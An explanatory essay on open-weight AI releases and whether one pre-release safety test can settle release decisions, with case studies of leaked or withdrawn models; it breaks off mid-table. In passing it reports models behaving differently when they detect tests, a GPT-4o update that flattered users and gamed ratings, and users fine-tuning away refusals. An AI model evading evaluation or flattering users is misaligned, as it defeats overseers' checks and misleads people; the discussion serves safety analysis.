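# Open-Weight Release and the Single-Gate Model of AI Safety Testing

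## Open-weight models and safety testing before release

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Companies that build the most capable models usually test them for dangerous abilities before deciding whether to release them, and this decision point is called the release gate. When a company keeps a model on its own servers, the gate is one of several controls, because the company can keep monitoring the model and change it later. When a company publishes the weights, the gate is close to the last control it has, so the test matters more. The test results are also more open to doubt, because other people can keep changing the model after testing ends.

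### Weights, downloads and served models

A language model is a neural network, a very large number of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. The weights record those strengths. During training, a computer runs examples through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the output. After training, the model's abilities are stored in the weights, and the program that runs them is short and generic by comparison. Anyone with the weights file and a powerful enough computer can run the model without anything more from the developer.

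Some open-weight models run on a personal device, while others need specialised hardware, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. The largest also take expertise to run and modify. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude that the risk of misuse of those models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. This is limited reassurance because, as they also point out, a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards once and post the result for everyone else.

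Most people never handle a model's weights. They use a served model, which runs on the developer's servers and answers them through a website or app. Programmers can also reach it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software send requests to another. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a scale of access that runs from models nobody outside the company can use, through apps and APIs, to downloadable weights, and finally to releases that also include the training data and code. Only the last kind has a good claim to be called "open source", though people use the term for all downloadable models. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

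The weights matter most for safety because they are enough to run the model and to alter it. A developer can publish them and still sell access to a hosted version of the same model. The Chinese company Moonshot earns money this way, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

### One harmful request, two routes

Suppose someone wants working code to break into a hospital's network, and asks a served model for it.

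The user first needs an account. The company may have checked the user's identity, which banks call "know your customer", and may reserve some functions for vetted users. The request then goes through an input filter, often a second, smaller model used only to detect prompts about hacking, weapons and similar topics. If the prompt passes, it reaches the main model, which developers have trained further on examples and human ratings so that it refuses such requests. They strengthen the refusals by collecting attacks that worked and training the model against them. If the model writes the code anyway, an output filter can stop the answer before the user sees it. The company also keeps logs, looks for suspicious patterns and closes accounts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, screens queries for hacking and biological-weapons risks in this way, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026)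 summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

The company can also reverse a release. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares that episode with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month from a single website, and OpenAI could not recall those copies.

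Now the same person downloads an open-weight model and types the same request at home.

| Safeguard on the served model | What becomes of it on a downloaded copy |
|---|---|
| Account check and power to ban | Nobody has to approve the user, and nobody can cut the user off |
| Input filter | Runs only if the user installs it and leaves it on |
| Refusal trained into the weights | Works at first, but the user can train it away |
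| Output filter | Runs only if the user installs it and leaves it on |
| Logs and monitoring | The developer sees nothing |
| Repair or withdrawal | Reaches only users who choose to update; old copies keep working |

Tse and colleagues write that safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, is the only mitigation that still applies after release. This slightly understates the value of filtering hazardous material out of the training data, which they also rate highly. A model cannot be talked into revealing what it never learned, although a user can still give it the missing documents. But both protections depend on the weights, which the user holds and can change. Casper and colleagues report that people have already made thousands of versions of open-weight text models specifically to disable the safeguards.

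Several monitored layers of safeguards protect a served model, but attackers still get through. One crowd-sourcing project gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, and Bengio and colleagues describe an ongoing contest in which developers patch weaknesses and attackers find new ones. Some companies also let customers retrain a served model through an API, which can override its refusals. Still, an attacker has to get past every layer, usually while logged in, and a trick that works today may stop working tomorrow. A company that hosts an open-weight model for its own customers can rebuild most of those layers, but only around its own servers, so an attacker can avoid them by using a different copy of the model.

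### Getting more out of a finished model

Users and testers have several ways to change what a model does once its developer has finished training it.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, which changes its weights. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on its own contracts so that the model drafts new ones in the firm's style.

Scaffolding is software around the model, such as tools, memory or a loop that lets it act step by step, and it does not change the weights. A model connected to a calculator, for example, will correctly do long sums it used to get wrong.

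Inference compute is the computation used to run a model, rather than to train it. A model solves more hard mathematics problems if it can write out pages of intermediate reasoning before it answers.

Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can, by any of these methods or by better prompting. A tester who gets a weak answer to a plain question might try again with worked examples in the prompt, better tools and twenty attempts instead of one.

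A low score on a safety test for a dangerous ability can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the tester did not try very hard to elicit it.

### How a pre-release test works

Testing begins with a list of harms grave enough to delay a release. Large developers list these harms in documents that Bengio and colleagues call Frontier AI Safety Frameworks. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. The lists largely overlap, covering help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, serious cyberattacks, and models that act on their own in ways people cannot control.

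For each harm, testers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which are standard tasks meant to show whether the model has the knowledge or skill that the harm would require. In biology, these may be expert-level questions. In cybersecurity, they are often capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of information. An uplift study tests more directly whether the model would help people cause harm. Testers give one group the model and another only the internet, assign both the same task, and measure how much better the first group does.

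Red-teamers then attack the system in any way they can think of. Because they can adapt as they go, they find failures that a fixed set of questions would miss. But their results are hard to reproduce, since the outcome can depend on who is on the team, how many rounds they get and what tools the model may use. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find problems does not show that the risk is low.

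Finally, the developer compares the results with a threshold, a line fixed beforehand between acceptable and unacceptable risk. Many frameworks attach an if-then commitment to each threshold. For example, a developer might commit that if a model gives a beginner meaningful help towards a biological weapon, it will not release the model without certain extra protections. In 2025, several developers tested new models, could not rule out that the models would give novices such help, and released them with additional safeguards.

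For a served model, the gate therefore has an option between approving and blocking release. Tse and colleagues sort models into a green zone (release), a yellow zone (release only with enhanced safeguards) and a red zone (suspend the release), and they find that open weights pose the most difficulty in the yellow zone. The usual yellow-zone safeguards are customer checks, API filters and oversight of how people deploy the model, and publishing the weights removes all three. The developer can still restrict who gets the weights, widen access in stages, or serve the model without releasing the weights. Tse and colleagues also recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a served one.

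Open-weight release also changes what to test. It makes sense to test a served model with its filters in place, since that is the system users will meet, but many users of an open-weight model will never run it with those filters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly calls for worst-case assessments, in which testers look at the harm a model could do after someone has fine-tuned it with bad intent.

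Safety testing before release has two weaknesses, whether or not the developer releases the model's weights. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in tests, so testing can miss a dangerous ability. As of early 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of no established way to check a developer's judgement that the remaining risk was acceptable.

That judgement often depends on marginal risk, which is how much releasing a model raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. Marginal risk can be negative, so the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) refers to how far a release would "increase or decrease" a given risk.

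### Who publishes weights, and why

Most of the strongest open-weight models in late 2026 come from China. *Comparison of Open-Weight Models*, a ranking by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4 at the top, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Another snapshot of the ranking also puts an American model, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, among the leaders. The leading open-weight models are not far behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the lag at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's new Ergo.

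Open release has benefits, including for safety. Researchers need the weights to study what happens inside a model, because an API shows them only the input and output text. After DeepSeek published its R1 model, outside groups could do safety research on a near-frontier model without asking the developer's permission. Open weights also let outsiders check whether a model behaves as its developer claims.

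Local control is probably the easiest benefit to picture. A clinic can keep patient records on its own machines. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, from a model small enough to run on their phones. It also describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

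Supporters also argue that open weights increase competition. In July 2026, companies including Microsoft, Meta and IBM signed Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which argues that open weights lower prices and keep customers from being tied to one supplier. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute makes a related political argument in *Media Monitor*, that open models help prevent a mass concentration of power.

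The letter's signatories also argue that if attackers have advanced AI, defenders need models of similar strength that they can inspect and run on their own systems. They concede that developers cannot control weights after releasing them. *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic was the only leading laboratory that declined to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement published by the company that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good", and he accepted much of the letter's argument about access and competition. He did not accept that broad access favours defenders. In biology he expects it to favour attackers, because a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence against it would take years.

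Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia sells chips and gains from every additional model that creates demand for them, as Axios pointed out in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). They still have a real disagreement, and the right answer probably depends on the danger, because a defender can sometimes patch a software flaw in days, but nobody can protect a population against a new virus that quickly.

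A pre-release test can mistakenly pass a dangerous open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies after release. It can also block a harmless one, which would deprive clinics, farmers and safety researchers of the model and leave customers with the few companies that serve closed models. Amodei wants mandatory pre-release tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with the results used to judge whether a given open model adds risk.

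## The single-gate testing model, premise by premise

The single-gate testing model is the view that one round of testing before release is enough to decide whether an AI model is safe to release. If the model passes, the developer may release it and need not reassess its safety, and if it fails, withholding it keeps the public safe from it. People rarely state the view this bluntly, but a rule that requires tests before release and nothing afterwards depends on it.

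The single-gate view is right only if six separate premises are true. These premises come from an analysis of the view, not from any law or standard.

1. Release is a single event with a date.
2. Few people outside the developer use the model before that date.
3. The model that testers examined is the model that the public gets.
4. If the developer refuses to release the model, the danger does not reach the public.
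5. Nobody can undo the release later.
6. The risk that testers measured at the gate remains a good guide to the risk afterwards.

Premises 1 to 3 together form the discrete-release assumption, that release cleanly separates a period without public exposure from a period with it. Premise 5 makes the gate final, because a developer who could undo a release could also correct a mistake. Premises 4 and 6 determine whether the test result is useful. Passing is reassuring only if the measured risk remains a good guide to the actual risk, and withholding a model that fails protects people only if this keeps the danger from reaching them.

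### Served models

A served model often has no single release date. OpenAI added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024 and over the following year gave it five major updates under the same name, each with new training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong with the April 2025 update, which the company had to withdraw.

Before launching the new version, OpenAI ran automated tests, asked experts to chat with it, and checked it for safety. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI launched it even though some of the experts had said it felt slightly off. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

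The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the new version was fuelling users' anger and urging them to act on impulse, as well as flattering them. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

A two-day rollout is still close to a single event, and only a few people had used the new version beforehand. But OpenAI undid the release within a week, so premise 5 (nobody can undo a release) is false for a model like this one.

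The early exposure did not help much either. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also just added to the model's training. The new version had therefore probably learned to get good ratings from users, and it did well on the test. OpenAI concluded that its tests would not catch everything and that real use helps it find subtle problems. It still relies on extensive testing before launch for the severe risks it already knows about.

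The public also has little way of knowing whether it is getting the model that testers examined. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) looked at nine companies that sell API access to their models. Seven publish numerical safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model they are using is the one in the safety report. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, covers "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking", while programmers can choose dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and nothing in the report links those names to the dated versions. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

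A developer can also change how a served model behaves without touching its weights, by rewriting the system prompt, adjusting a filter or sending some requests to a different model. Only two of the nine companies flag safety-relevant changes in their release notes. Abraham and Bucknall could measure only what companies disclose, so some companies may keep internal records that match every test to a version. Anthropic comes closest to doing this in public, since it names the fixed version it tested.

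A more drastic reversal came in June 2026. Anthropic had just launched Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for a restricted group of partners, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored Fable 5 about two weeks later. The restored version fell back to another model, Opus 4.8, for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). Fable 5 therefore has two release dates, and the system released in July was different from the one released in June.

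Withdrawal can be slower when several companies serve the same model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, and Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's cloud service listed an end date 143 days later.

Refusing to serve a model keeps the public from using it, though perhaps not from using a rival's model with the same abilities. The risk measurement goes out of date whenever the developer updates the model or users find a way to get more out of it. But the developer of a served model can test again, tighten a filter or restore an older version, so it can often recover from a wrong decision at the gate.

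### Published weights

Uploading a model's weights is much closer to a single event. The research firm SemiAnalysis dates the release of Z.AI's GLM-5.2 to 16 June 2026, the day its page appeared on Hugging Face, a large website where developers post weights. Premise 1, that release has one date, holds for most such uploads.

Leaving aside use inside the company, premise 2, that few people used the model before that date, holds if the developer releases the weights first but fails if the developer has already been serving the model to the public.

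Premise 3, that the public gets what the testers examined, fits model weights very well. Anyone can compute a file's hash, a short string of characters that changes if the file does. If a developer publishes the hash of the file it tested, a downloader can check that their copy is identical. Abraham and Bucknall found that one hosting company, Replicate, already labels the models it runs with hashes.

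The match lasts only until someone modifies the file. Z.AI's download page for GLM-5.3 lists three fine-tuned versions and 37 quantized ones, which store the weights at lower precision to use less memory. People who use an open-weight model through a hosting company may not know which version they are using. For instance, Together AI discloses the precision at which it runs OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but Groq does not.

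Refusing to publish keeps the weights from the public unless someone steals or leaks them. It may not protect the public from the danger (premise 4), because another developer may release a model that can do the same things, or the developer that refused may be offering the same model through an API.

Open weights fit the single-gate model best on premise 5, because the developer cannot recall released copies. Tse and colleagues call weight releases "one-directional" for this reason. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 before the government's order, it could have shut down its own service, but everyone else's copies would have kept running.

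Premise 6, that the measured risk stays a good guide, is much weaker. The original file does not change, but people fine-tune it, connect it to new tools and give it more computing time, while rival models and society's defences also change. Tse and colleagues write that comparing a model with the alternatives on release day does not settle how much harm it could do later. They want developers to test again after any material change to the training, tools or release method. A developer can do that for its own next version, but it cannot act on the results for copies that other people already hold.

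| Premise | Served model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Release is one event with a date | Often false, because developers release in phases and keep updating | Mostly true, because the upload has a date |
| 2. Few outsiders use the model beforehand | Roughly true of a new model, apart from trial users and partners | True if the weights come first, false if the developer already serves the model |
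| 3. The public gets what testers examined | Outsiders cannot confirm it, and the next update can make it false | True of the original file, and easy to check if the developer publishes a hash |
| 4. Refusal keeps the danger from the public | True of this model, but rivals may offer the same abilities | True of this file unless it leaks, but rivals or an API may offer the same abilities |
| 5. Nobody can undo the release | False | True in practice |
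| 6. The measured risk stays a good guide | Doubtful, but the developer can test again and respond | Doubtful, and the developer cannot change or recall existing copies |

### Hard cases

Many developers both serve a model and publish its weights, though the table treats these as alternatives. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, which Musk called its best model of the previous year, according to Jiang in *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*. People had been able to use the model through xAI long before that. Until the weights were published, outsiders could not retrain the model or run it without filters. Ordinary users already had access, and withholding the weights would not have removed it.

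The discrete-release assumption still holds in this case if it applies to each kind of access separately, so that opening an API is one release and publishing the weights is another. The months of API service are useful evidence for deciding whether to publish the weights, but a developer learns from them mainly what people do with a model behind filters and monitoring, and much less about what people will do with a copy they can retrain.

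Sometimes a developer releases a model's weights very soon after launching it. Scientific American reported that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the weights among that month's releases. Ten days leaves little time to learn from running the model as a service, and Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers after three days because it had run out of computing capacity.

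Announcing a release date in advance creates a further problem, because testing works as a gate only if the developer is willing to miss that date. When xAI published Grok 2.5, Musk promised the weights of Grok 3 in about six months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 more cautiously. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at the company, write that vetted security partners tried the model first and that Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. But on the day of the announcement, Z.AI planned to post the weights in two weeks, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, so it presumably expected the model to pass.

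Gated downloads also fit the single-gate model poorly. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places them between a closed API and an unrestricted download, because the developer gives the weights only to people who meet its conditions. There is no single release date, since approved people get the file on different days. Even before the public has access, the developer cannot be sure of getting any copy back. If one recipient posts the file online, the release becomes open without the developer having decided to open it. The last decision the developer controls may therefore be its approval of that recipient, and it will not know this when it gives the approval.

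Developers also publish models in families, and may release several versions of one model as it improves. Z.AI published GLM-5 in February 2026, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. Each release can have its own gate, but a series of sensible decisions can still add up to a bad one. Suppose a developer allows each new model to score up to ten points higher than the one before on a test of dangerous skills. After five releases the score could be fifty points higher, and every model would have passed. Tse and colleagues warn about this accumulation and recommend that developers periodically review the whole trend.

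GLM-5.3 is also relevant to the hardest case for the single-gate model, a derivative that is more capable than its parent. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, the product of the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. All the improvement came from post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of long computer tasks, GLM-5.2 scored 4.6 and GLM-5.3 scored 28.3.

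GLM-5.3 also improved at cyber tasks, and far more at turning software flaws into working attacks than at finding them. Its score for finding flaws, on a test called CyberGym, rose from 77.2 to 84.5, while its score for exploiting them, on ExploitBench, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. On ExploitGym, it solved 105 of 869 tasks within two hours, against 29 for GLM-5.2. Z.AI writes that the ability to exploit flaws developed faster than it expected.

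GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 come from the same base and the same company, so GLM-5.3 is closer to a sibling of GLM-5.2 than a child. It is still good evidence of how much a model that has already been through a gate can gain from further training. Few people who download weights could repeat that training, but another AI company might be able to.

Z.AI at least had to decide again whether to release when it finished the stronger model. If an outside group had built that model from published weights, Z.AI would have had no say. European Union rules partly cover this situation. Tse and colleagues explain that a company that significantly changes a model's capabilities or risks legally becomes its "provider", with a provider's duties. This creates a new gate for a company that regulators can find, but probably not for an anonymous group that wants to cause harm.

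### The argument and the counterargument

The case for applying the single-gate model to open weights runs as follows.

1. Until a developer uploads a model's weights, the public cannot copy or retrain them.
2. The upload happens on a known date, and the file that people download is the file that testers examined.
3. After the upload, nobody can recall every copy.
4. So the upload decision is the developer's last chance to keep the weights from the public.
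5. Testers can measure the risk before the upload, and their result remains a good guide afterwards.
6. If the risk is too high, refusing to upload keeps the danger from the public.
7. So one good test before the upload can settle the safety decision.

The reasoning is sound through step 4, the developer's last chance, apart from the complications of gated downloads and leaks. Zhang similarly argues that developers of open-weight models are under special pressure to get their pre-release work right. The final conclusion also requires that the measurement lasts and that refusal works, and neither claim follows from the fact that weights cannot be recalled.

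The counterargument concentrates on the measurement.

1. What a model can do depends on its weights, and also on the training, tools and computing time that users add.
2. Users go on adding these after release, with better methods than testers had.
3. The harm that a model can do also depends on which other models exist and how well people can defend themselves.
4. So the risk from published weights can rise or fall after the test, even though the original file stays the same.
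5. Testers can imitate some of the later changes, but only with methods that they know about and can afford.
6. So a model can pass a careful test and still become too dangerous later.
7. By then the developer cannot take it back.

Both arguments rely on the fact that nobody can recall the weights. In the first, this is the reason to put all the effort into one test, and in the second, it is why a mistake in that test would be so serious.

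A defender of the single gate has a good reply, which is to change what the test measures. Testers can run the worst-case assessments that the Singapore Consensus calls for, give the model the best tools available, and require a result far enough below the limit to leave room for later improvements.

This makes a pass much more informative, but somebody still has to decide how much margin to leave below the limit. The growth in cyber ability surprised Z.AI even though it knew the model and had chosen the training. A tester trying to predict what strangers will do over several years has a harder job. The reply works best for models far below the limit, where even a large surprise would not matter.

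### The last decision and a sufficient test

Much of the appeal of the single-gate model comes from treating two separate claims as one. The first, which concerns the developer's power after the upload, is that the release gate is the last decision about the weights that the developer controls. The second, which concerns how much the test can reveal, is that passing the test at that gate is enough to make the release safe.

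The first can be true while the second is false. Under a hypothetical rule that allowed a developer to publish any model scoring below 40 on ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 would have passed easily with 24.4. Two months later, more training on the same base had produced a model that scored 54.4. If a rival laboratory could have done similar training on the published weights, the original score was a poor guide to what those weights made possible. Publishing GLM-5.2 would still have been the last decision its developer controlled.

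Both claims were false for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, because the tests missed the fault and a later decision fixed it. They may both be true for a small open-weight model that remains harmless even after determined fine-tuning. Such a model falls roughly within what Tse and colleagues call the green zone, which covers a model only if the versions people might make from it are also acceptably safe.

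A developer usually learns more when a model fails a test than when it passes. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." Zhang reports that in the same month, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

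So a gate provides better grounds for refusing to release a model than for releasing it. A refusal does limited good if a rival publishes an equally dangerous model the next month, but the developer can reverse a refusal, unlike an upload, when it learns more.

Few open-weight models have been through a test rigorous enough to rely on this heavily. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 open-weight model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against evaluation standards designed for the particular risks of open weights. One family met the standards, and most met none of them. Casper and colleagues read the published documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. Only the documentation for OpenAI's gpt-oss reported testing what happens when someone tampers with the weights, though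 the developers of the other nine may have run such tests without reporting them.

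## Why a weight release cannot be undone, and what that demands of the decision

After publishing a model's weights, a developer can delete the download page in minutes and decide differently about its next model. But deleting the page does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. The release is irreversible in the sense that the developer can no longer be reasonably sure that no outsider has a working copy.

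### What the developer gives up

Copies of released weights persist, and people can take them across borders, out of reach of any company or government that wants them back. This is one reason *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern. A licence lets the developer sue violators it can find, but it adds little protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for a Brussels think tank, cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models ended up in Chinese military use although Meta's licence forbade it.

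A fix to an open-weight model reaches only the people who install it. When OpenAI restored the older version of GPT-4o, every user got it, including those who had noticed nothing wrong, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected file and ask people to switch. Someone who prefers the old version because it refuses less has no reason to switch. Honest users may not switch either, because a popular model gets built into other companies' products, and replacing it takes work. Tse and colleagues warn that when a large share of applications are built on a few open models, one uncorrected flaw can make many unrelated products fail in the same way.

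The developer also cannot see what people do with the weights, and it usually cannot trace an attack to a particular copy. Tse and colleagues suggest some indirect signals, such as abuse of similar served models, publicly posted derivatives, and incident reports shared between companies. These signals reflect what people do in the open. They would miss a group that retrains a model privately and tells no one, so a developer may never find out that a release was a mistake.

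### What happened to the copies

In February 2023 Meta offered a language model named LLaMA to researchers, approving applications case by case. On 3 March someone posted a link to a torrent of the weights on the message board 4chan. A torrent has no central server to shut down, because people who have the file send pieces of it directly to people who want it. CyberScoop reported that the model was soon easy to get from several torrents, and that someone had asked Meta to add a torrent link to the company's code page.

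Meta did not deny the leak. It sent copyright takedown requests, and one user's copy on the code-sharing site GitHub went offline, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. The head of Hugging Face warned users not to upload the weights. These steps made LLaMA harder to find on respectable websites but did not affect the torrents.

Unlike LLaMA, which became public against its developer's wishes, WizardLM-2 became public because its developers missed a required test. A team at Microsoft Research Asia released it on 15 or 16 April 2024 (accounts differ) and deleted it within hours. An employee explained, in a report excerpted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*, that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve every model before publication, after testing for problems such as violent or disturbing content.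 The researchers apologised. In a post that Android Authority reproduced, they wrote that they had not released a model for months and did not know the new process, so they had "accidentally missed" the toxicity test.

By then, several people had downloaded the model and put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The hosting company OctoAI, which had not made the model, had already started running it for customers. It later published its own *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, after the public already had the model.

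Microsoft could not easily have demanded the copies back. The re-uploaded page, Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which lets anyone redistribute the files and does not let the owner withdraw that permission. In late July 2026, more than two years after the deletion, the page showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month.

Microsoft withdrew another model in 2025, this time because of how people had used it. VibeVoice turns text into up to 90 minutes of speech with as many as four speakers. Microsoft released it on 25 August and the weights of a larger version a day later. In a statement dated 5 September on its *VibeVoice* page (2025), the company wrote that it had removed the code after finding people using the tool in ways that did not fit its stated purpose. It also took down the larger model's weights, which had been public for nine or ten days, but left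 a smaller version available.

That was long enough for someone to upload a copy of the larger model, on 4 September, and Hugging Face's *vibevoice-models*, a page that preserves the files, still offers it. Microsoft had tried to build in protection with an audible notice that AI had generated the speech, a hidden watermark, and logs of requests that it could check for abuse. The page's maintainer writes that all of these survive in the copies, but this cannot be true of the logs, because a model running on somebody's own computer sends nothing to Microsoft. As for the watermark, Tse and colleagues point out that people can remove labelling that a developer has built into a model's weights.

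By August 2026, a compressed version, Hugging Face's *VibeVoice 7B GGUF for audio.cpp*, had made the model easier to run than it was when Microsoft withdrew it. In a quick check on one high-end gaming graphics card, the compressed version made 52 seconds of speech in about nine seconds and used some 13 gigabytes of the card's memory.

The fourth case is a partial withdrawal. In autumn 2025 Google's open-weight model Gemma produced a false claim about the US senator Marsha Blackburn, who accused the company of defamation. Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reports that Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models, but kept it available to programmers through an API. Google said it had never meant Gemma for factual questions from consumers.

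In a letter to Google's chief executive, Blackburn (2025) replied that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications, which the removal did not affect. She wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma, though the figure is probably the number of downloads, not people. Her letter ends by telling Google to shut its models down until it can control them. Google could have shut down Gemini, its main served model, that same day, but it had no way to shut down the copies of Gemma already downloaded.

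The company did not get its model back in any of these cases, and WizardLM-2 became permanently available after only a few hours online. These cases are a somewhat biased sample, because a model that nobody copied before its developer deleted it would not have made the news. A developer might well be able to withdraw an obscure model within a day or two. But models from famous laboratories are the kind that raise serious safety questions, and people will be ready to copy them almost at once.

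The cases provide much less evidence about harm. WizardLM-2 was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B, whose weights were already public, and the missed test was for offensive text. No company in the four cases acted because the model might help someone build a weapon.

### Degrees of irreversibility

Existing copies may be hard to find, expensive to run or not worth running, so a developer could reasonably argue that a release is partly reversible in practice.

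Hosting sites can delist a model. Bengio and colleagues consider delisting a significant barrier for many casual misusers, though a motivated person can still get a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. Delisting also depends on the site's willingness to act, and Hugging Face still hosts the WizardLM-2 copy.

Hardware limits who can run the largest models. WizardLM-2 has 141 billion weights, and at the common precision of two bytes each they take up 282 gigabytes, about nine times the memory of the best gaming card. Many open-weight models of 2026 are larger. But people can rent suitable machines by the hour, compress the weights, or wait for hardware to get cheaper. Hardware requirements slow the spread of a dangerous model and exclude people with little money or skill, but they don't let the developer stop anyone who can pay.

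Hosting companies also stop serving old models. According to the *WizardLM-2 8x22B* page on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosting companies, no provider has served the model since 18 November 2026, after a run of about 31 months. The companies dropped it without any recall, presumably because customers had better models to choose from. But the nearly ten thousand downloads in one month of 2026 suggest that people keep downloading old models, and an old file keeps all its abilities.

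Irreversibility comes in degrees if it means how much use continues after a withdrawal. How much a withdrawal helps depends on the kind of harm. Voice-cloning fraud does damage roughly in proportion to the number of fraudsters, so delisting a speech model and making it harder to install could prevent much of it. But a model that could help make a pandemic virus is dangerous even if only one capable group has it. Delisting might remove 99% of the users without removing that group, because it is the kind of user that would have kept a copy.

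Serving a model is not perfectly reversible either. Withdrawing the model does not undo fraud already committed with it or delete malicious code it has already written. Its weights could also be stolen, although as of December 2025 Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case. Still, withdrawing a served model prevents most of its future harm, while withdrawing published weights prevents only harm from people who would not bother to find another copy.

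### The value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed a similar decision, whether a society should develop or preserve a natural area. The society can preserve the area now and still develop it later, but it cannot restore the area once it is developed. If people will learn more about the area's worth over the next few years, preserving it now has a benefit that a comparison of today's best estimates leaves out, which is the chance to act on what they learn. Arrow and Fisher called this benefit quasi-option value, usually shortened to option value.

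Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. He showed that planners choose the irreversible plan too often if they replace an uncertain future with its average and then pick the best plan for that average. He called this the irreversibility effect. It applies even to a planner who is indifferent to risk and cares only about the average result.

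Waiting to release the weights has option value only if people learn something in the meantime and would act on it. A developer committed to a release date might not act on what it learns.

The following example uses invented numbers. A developer has a new model that will bring a benefit of 100 if it is safe. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous in a way that testing has not yet shown. If it is dangerous and the developer has published the weights, the loss is 800. If the developer has only served the model, it can withdraw it when the danger becomes clear, and the loss is 80. The developer can also wait, which reduces the benefit by 15 because users get the model later. Assume for now that waiting reveals every danger, so the developer releases the model only if it is safe.

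| | Publish the weights | Serve the model |
|---|---|---|
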